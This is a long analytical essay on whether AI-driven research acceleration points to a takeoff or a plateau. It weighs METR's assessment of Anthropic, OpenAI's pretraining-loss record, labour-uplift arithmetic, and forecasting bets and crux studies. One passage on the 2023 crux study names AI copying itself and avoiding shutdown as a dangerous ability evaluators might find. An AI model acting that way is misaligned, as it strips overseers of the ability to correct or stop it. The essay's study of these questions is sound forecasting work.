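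Other failures have been similarly short-lived. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes four attempts to have AI write a research paper from start to finish. Three broke down while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. By the summer, the agents working on the two unpublished questions could do nearly all of that work. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the score on a benchmark in which agents refine small language models rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

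Most of these improvements came on tasks with a score, so someone who expects a plateau can say they aren't evidence about open-ended research. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to that kind of research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how one researcher tried to hand over his tasks to AI in February, and the AI failed at all of them. In October, the best models scored 65% on a larger set that includes planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, and an average of 65% doesn't show whether planning itself improved.

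Today's failures are weak evidence mainly because they were likely under both views. Suppose failure on the unpublished questions in mid-2026 had a probability of 0.8 under the takeoff view and 0.95 under the plateau view. A reader who gave takeoff a 20% chance should then lower it to about 17%. Success would have raised it to 50%, because success was four times as likely under the takeoff view (0.2 against 0.05). These probabilities are invented, but a large gap between the two failure probabilities would be hard to justify for tests held this early. Failure would become stronger evidence for a plateau if it continued for several generations of models while scores on checkable tasks kept rising.

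Small samples make such a pattern hard to see. If AI's true success rate on questions like these rose from 10% to 40% within a year, AI would still fail both questions in a second two-question test 36% of the time. A larger test is expensive because each question needs an expert who has already worked on it and can spend days on the review. Experiments closer to the scale of real model development also need much more compute. OpenRSI, a project building tests of AI research, has published sample tasks that take about 5,800 to 20,900 GPU-hours per run, compared with the 3,000 that Epoch AI gave each model.

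Contamination adds to the work, because a question is useful only until its answer reaches the training data. Epoch AI's question stayed useful for one generation of models. Researchers who want to follow progress have to keep finding new questions, so some of the change in results will come from the new questions rather than the models.

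## Reading evidence of acceleration from inside AI companies

Outsiders can test how AI handles a research question, but only an AI company can see whether its research as a whole has sped up. In the autumn of 2026, two companies shared some of their internal evidence. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its internal records, and OpenAI published a measure of progress that it had previously kept private. Both sources suggest that progress has accelerated, but it is much less clear from them how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

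### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

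In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower, covering only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, while the plateau view is mostly about tasks that are not well specified.

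The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| METR's calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval of the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty varies across the test tasks, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This assumption determines whether a point gained in 2026 is worth more than one gained in 2024. At the low end of 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration.

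METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

A single jump in capability at Mythos, with growth otherwise at the old rate, can't explain Anthropic's newer unreleased models, which are too far above the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the company's public models could argue for that explanation. A jump may still account for part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also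 fits the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper trend may continue after the effect of a jump, which doesn't repeat.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the few findings that bear directly on a plateau, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A year is also a short horizon, since a company two years away from running out of easily specified work might not see a bottleneck yet.

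Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and its forecasts for a future model. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations very uncertain.

### What would have happened without AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the figure that led Lifland and colleagues to doubt their model.

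An estimate like this compares Anthropic, whose measured pace rose from 1 to 1.9, with an unobservable version of the company that has the same staff and chips but no help from AI. Suppose new training methods and more researchers would have raised that company's pace to 1.5 anyway. AI then explains only 0.4 of the extra 0.9, or 44%. If ideas were instead getting harder to find, and the pace without AI would have slowed to 0.8, then AI explains more than the whole acceleration, because it also made up for the slowdown. The 1.5 and 0.8 are invented, but the measured pace is 1.9 in both cases, so the benchmark trend can't show which is closer to the truth.

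METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

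The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), responded to METR with a different explanation. Progress across the industry had already sped up once, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. On this account, each company's rate of progress doubled once, when it began training models to reason on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

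This explanation is attractive because it accounts for two similar events with one cause, and it agrees with METR about late 2025. METR's account requires AI to have become the main cause during 2026 while the pace stayed roughly the same, which is possible but something of a coincidence. METR's reasons for believing this are redacted, so outsiders can't evaluate them. The next year of data should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic was only catching up on reasoning, its progress should now continue along a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration and AI keeps improving, the line should bend upward again.

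### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it may have increased researchers' output by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI may now be multiplying the output of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra infers the effect on algorithmic progress from the effect on capabilities, then infers the effect on research labour from the effect on algorithmic progress, and each inference requires its own assumptions.

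Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose that each used to contribute 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 and compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3, three times as much as before. If algorithms had originally contributed two thirds of the growth, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra arrives at 2.5 to 3 and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

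This calculation assumes that every point on the index requires the same percentage gain in compute or efficiency. If points have become easier to gain, the true acceleration is smaller. With METR's figure of 1.4 for overall progress and equal contributions from compute and algorithms, algorithms would have sped up by a factor of only 1.8.

The word "algorithms" also covers much work on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company can buy data, so if Anthropic bought much more or much better data in 2026, its models could have improved faster without its researchers getting any more done in a day. The experiment covers only the first stage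 of training, at a small scale, so it doesn't show that this happened.

Cotra converts the speed-up in algorithmic progress into an increase in research labour by assuming that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. The table below shows the increase in labour needed at other values of σ, with the production function and equal weights used earlier for compute bottlenecks.

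| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed at σ = 0.6 | At σ = 1 (Cotra) | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 times | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| 2.5 times | 40 times | 6.3 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 times | impossible | 9 times | 6.1 times |

At σ = 0.6, extra labour can never raise output more than 2.8-fold. If algorithmic progress at Anthropic has tripled, and compute for experiments has grown no faster than before, this strict version of the compute bottleneck must be wrong. That may be the most informative result the assessment could give about a plateau, although it concerns a ceiling set by compute, not by people. But METR's confidence about compute applies to training, not experiments. If Anthropic also gave its experiments more chips than the old trend would have, it needed less extra labour than the table shows.

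Cotra's last step accounts for the time since AI began to speed up progress. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Hiring made up for this at the old pace, but AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold a faster one. Cotra therefore raises the estimate from a range of 4 to 9 to about 10, and stresses that the true value could be a lot higher or lower.

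That adjustment may be too small. Suppose that efficiency used to triple every year and that the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Keeping Cotra's other assumptions, the labour uplift needed is:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4 times | 7 times | 12 times |
| Tripled | 9 times | 27 times | 81 times |

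An uplift of 81 is hard to believe for a company where people still choose the projects and check the results. If the assumptions imply that figure, at least one of them is probably wrong. The easiest changes would be to assume a smaller acceleration or a higher return to research.

Even an uplift of 10 is a lot. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, an uplift of 10 requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work that used to fill a researcher's time. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. That finding is compatible with an uplift of 10 if people direct agents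 that do most of the work, but little time would remain for slow meetings and hard decisions.

### What staff and code counts can tell

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. That figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Since the calculation above can produce anything from 4 to 81, its agreement with the staff's figure doesn't confirm much.

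People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers worked with AI on some randomly chosen tasks and without it on others. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is poor evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now. The error in judgement is still relevant, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

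In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research made similar criticisms of the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported from Mythos. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long staff spent on it, and what the company's leaders believed the true speed-up was. It argued that if the leaders think the survey reveals little, they should say so or leave it out.

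An accurate answer can mislead too. Suppose a researcher uses AI to produce twenty charts in an afternoon, which would have taken her two weeks by hand. She can accurately report that she made them about twenty times as fast. But without AI she would have made only the two charts she needed, and the other eighteen may be worth very little. Her uplift on the work she would have done anyway is much smaller than on the work she did.

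Counts of code have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the count measures quantity and not quality. Code also takes less effort to produce once AI writes it, so people will use more of it for tasks they would once have done in a few lines.

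Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August is more relevant to the question because it measures who directs the work rather than how much text is produced. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude models supplied the ratings, and the tasks that AI leads first are presumably the easiest to hand over, so the early part of the curve can't show whether AI will take over the last tasks as quickly. Someone who expects a plateau could accept all the data so far and still expect Claude's share to stop rising at 70%.

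### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence does not depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presents the company's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

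Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 17% higher, compared with about 2% higher for a fall of 0.022.

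The size of the break depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. Some of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, after GPT-4, in how the models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to guess, so the change could have hidden some early progress and made the later fall in loss look steeper. OpenAI also admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

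In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it solved the problem, and a company leader described the resulting model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the improvements its researchers had saved up and use the computing power that had been growing in the meantime.

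The figures are consistent with 2026 being a year of catching up. On METR's two lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it, an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole period. If 2026 was a year of catching up, the fall should slow to roughly that rate once the backlog of improvements runs out. If AI is finding the improvements, there is no backlog to run out, and the steep fall could continue. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki expects that a burst of new training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already caused most of the 2026 break.

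Capability can also rise while loss stays about the same. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves this stage out altogether. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's loss record. Anthropic's loss too seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

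METR found no break in the broader capability indices matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation from three of its researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while loss stood still, then slowed just as pretraining picked up. If so, two trends that each looked dramatic alone partly cancelled out. Someone looking only at the loss record would have inferred a plateau at OpenAI in 2025 and would expect a takeoff today.

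### The twofold threshold and who reports it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets this threshold if it satisfies two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

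Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The company wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic once kept up a pace 20% above that average, METR's 1.9 becomes about 1.6 under the policy. (The 20% is invented.)

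Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

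The public statement was defensible, but it presented a close and uncertain estimate as a clear negative. A single cut-off encourages this because a company has extra obligations on one side of it, even though nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2.03.

Anthropic has reasons both to report rapid progress and to play it down. Rapid progress impresses investors and supports its warnings about AI, but crossing the threshold brings extra duties and attention from regulators. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster, an explanation that is plausible but also suits its commercial interests. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its position by publishing its loss record, though it did so while proposing that the industry adopt loss as a shared measure.

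METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies for future access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Readers who can't see the evidence should therefore place less weight on the estimate than METR can, although these facts don't show that the estimate is biased in a particular direction.

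### What a doubling says about a later plateau

Even a perfectly measured doubling would be compatible with a plateau, and the mathematics of research shows why. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten in a single step and then never helps any more than that. Progress jumps, but the easy ideas run out faster, and the pace sinks back towards its old level. With the assumptions used above (efficiency used to triple every year, as did training compute, and the return to research is 1), it would look like this:

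| Time after the uplift | Algorithmic progress, compared with before | Overall progress, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |

A company in the first row would report that AI had doubled its rate of progress, but two years later that rate would have fallen almost to its original level. Its models would still be better than they would have been without the speedup, because the company would keep the gains made in the meantime.

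How long the doubling lasts is therefore more informative than its size. On the same assumptions, AI's contribution to labour must grow ninefold every year just to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace. If Anthropic's progress stayed at the new level through 2027 without more compute or better data, it would be hard to argue that AI's help had reached a ceiling. The record is too short to tell yet, because the faster pace began in October 2025 and METR thinks AI became its main cause only later.

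Cotra's more dramatic conclusion, which is conditional, is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This requires the uplift to compound, so Anthropic would have to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and a doubling doesn't show that it does.

The finding still deserves some weight. Suppose a reader thought that an AI-driven doubling by late 2026 had a probability of 0.5 under the takeoff view and 0.25 under the plateau view. If the reader were sure it had happened, a 20% belief in takeoff would rise to 33%. But METR might also have reported a doubling if something else was the cause, such as the late arrival of reasoning training. Suppose it would report one 90% of the time when AI was the cause and 30% of the time when it wasn't. The report then has a probability of 0.6 under the takeoff view and 0.45 under the plateau view, and the reader's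 belief rises only to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the redactions weaken the evidence by keeping outsiders from ruling out other causes.

The doubling may matter more for a government's timetable than for its choice between the two views. If progress stays at twice its old pace, a level of capability that seemed three years away arrives in eighteen months, which is how long the government in the earlier example needs to prepare. This is true even if AI levels off soon afterwards.

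## Getting the two sides to commit beforehand

Weighing METR's doubling as evidence required invented probabilities, because few people on either side had written down how likely they thought it was. Someone who makes a forecast beforehand can't decide afterwards that the result was to be expected. Several groups have tried to get opponents in the AI debate to make such forecasts, but they first struggled to find anything the opponents disagreed about.

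### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, argued with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about how a takeoff would unfold. Both expected AI to surpass people rather than plateau. Christiano expected it to speed up economic growth for years first, while Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until AI suddenly pulled far ahead, a scenario often called a hard takeoff.

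Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any question about AI, science or technology. He was frustrated that they could each look back at the same events and find support for their own view. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, which left little to bet on. But he named some events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but they couldn't find good terms because Yudkowsky could collect only when the end of the world was near.

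Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, a gold medal was twice as likely on his forecast, so if an AI won one, his credibility relative to Christiano's would double. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84).

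Christiano also wrote down how much a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The first change implies that he gave the medal a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and a 6% chance if not, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Four years without a medal would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

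Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out detailed terms for conceding, which *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces. The AI had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred full attempts. He also had to clarify what the prediction covered, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant the contest itself and would have given the looser version a 10% chance.

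In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

It is less clear what Christiano's loss showed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The score needed for gold also depends on how well the human contestants do, which is why Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* calls medals "a fickle metric". Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving a contest's hardest problem, and neither model did so in 2025.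 If the two men had bet on that instead, he would apparently have won.

Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He later added that Yudkowsky had picked, from Christiano's forecasts, the one he disagreed with most. Choosing the bet this way makes Christiano more likely to lose, but a loss also counts a little less against him, because anyone who makes many forecasts will have a few bad ones for an opponent to find.

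How AI won also matters. Christiano had thought a medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort than on the smooth scaling of machine learning, mainly because he worried that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in an easy year. A language model that writes ordinary proofs looks more like continued scaling, so moving to 50% on a hard takeoff is probably too much, although the medal is still good evidence that powerful AI will come sooner than he thought. After the bet, one reader said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were", since the two men had recorded their probabilities much more carefully than their reasons.

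### Why a good crux is hard to find

A crux is a question whose answer would move the two sides of a dispute closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, searched systematically for cruxes with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

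The participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse humanity never recovers from) by 2100. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and proposing questions, most of which would be answered by 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, while the median concerned participant put in 31.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after GPT-4.

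One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by an average of 1.2 points, or about 5%.

There is a mathematical reason for such a small number. A person's belief today has to equal the average of what they would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose a takeoff supporter and a plateau supporter consider some milestone in AI research (the numbers are invented):

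| Person | Chance of the milestone | Belief in takeoff today | If AI reaches it | If AI misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same expectations* | | | | |
| Takeoff supporter | 50% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Plateau supporter | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| *Different expectations* | | | | |
| Takeoff supporter | 80% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Plateau supporter | 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

When both people give the milestone the same chance, the gap stays at 60 points whatever the result. With other numbers, one result could narrow the gap, but the other would then widen it, and the average would still be 60 as long as the takeoff supporter remains the more confident of the two. When they expect different results, either result cuts the gap to 30.

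Two sides can therefore expect evidence to bring them together only if they predict different evidence. The failure at the CSET workshop thus gave the participants no reason to expect the next few years to narrow their disagreement.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. But the participants in the 2023 project could summarise each other's arguments well, and they still hardly changed their minds.

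The Forecasting Research Institute found larger differences in the two groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The groups also wanted different evidence. Research on making AI safe mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, which takes up much of the public debate, was a weak crux for both.

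The project was about catastrophe, so its 5% doesn't apply directly to the dispute about takeoff. Two of its other results are more relevant. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

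### Forecasts that depend on a milestone

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming some milestone has already happened. Eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that effective training compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

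| Assumption | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some far more sceptical |

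RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. The month-long projects nearly closed the gap between experts and superforecasters, and METR concludes that observing them would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But the gap closed because the superforecasters raised their forecasts, while the experts hardly changed theirs. Even then, both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. If AI reached this milestone, the two groups would roughly agree, but that would not settle whether a takeoff was coming.

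The milestone would also come late. In 2026, agents failed even the six-day questions that Kirgis and colleagues set. By the time AI outperforms people over a month, a government that needs eighteen months to prepare may no longer have enough time.

The groups still disagreed most about what an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become as able as people in general. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention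 to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

With only 18 participants, a few different answers could shift these medians, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Still, the pattern resembles the results of the 2023 project, in which the groups also agreed far more about AI's abilities than about the consequences.

### What the two camps signed together

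The joint essay in Asterisk is the clearest public commitment by both camps. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* listed what they all expected over the next few years. Much of the list depends on the term "strong AGI". They define this as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

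Some of these expectations can already be compared with events.

| What both camps expected in late 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly even ARC-AGI-3 | On course, including on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research speeds it up, but not dramatically | Unclear: METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled |
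| In early 2029, AI still can't independently discover new science | Doubtful: AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, though people chose the problems |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail to book a flight reliably | Open |

A prediction that both camps share can't favor one over the other, even if it fails. Neither camp expected the new mathematics, though it is a somewhat bigger surprise for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely" that the world of early 2029 would look much like that of 2025. The line about acceleration could have been more useful if it had given a number instead of "dramatically". If it had said "less than 1.5 times", METR's estimate would count against everyone who signed on to it. Because it gave no number, each of them can decide now whether a doubling is dramatic.

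Narayanan and Kapoor also make a one-sided commitment in the essay. They accept that if strong AGI arrives and is in use within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful", and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself repeatedly. This is a real concession, though "no longer useful" would let them drop the view without admitting that it was mistaken. The *AI 2027* side thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within the same decade. If it doesn't, that will count only mildly against their dramatic forecast, because they put the odds close to even. Both commitments can be checked around 2035.

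The five authors agree more on policy than on long-run forecasts. They want independent audits of AI companies, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow developments. They all think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, including the two who don't expect one.

### How the forecasts have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of near-term forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

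| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
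| AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize ones | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

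These five misses probably have a common cause, so they count less against the sceptics than five independent misses would. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who misjudged whether it would last would have guessed too low on most of the table.

The record is also mixed. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of the year may be too high. He also says that company leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been good guides if readers had allowed six to 18 months, so the leaders were wrong mainly about speed.

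Superforecasters were the main sceptics in both of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, and their forecasts of how fast AI's abilities will grow now deserve less trust. It's less obvious that their forecasts of the consequences do too. That is where they differ most from the experts, and events have not yet tested anyone's forecasts there. The institute has raised the same question about its 2023 forecasts, most of which come due in 2030, and leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should add to trust in a forecast for 2100.

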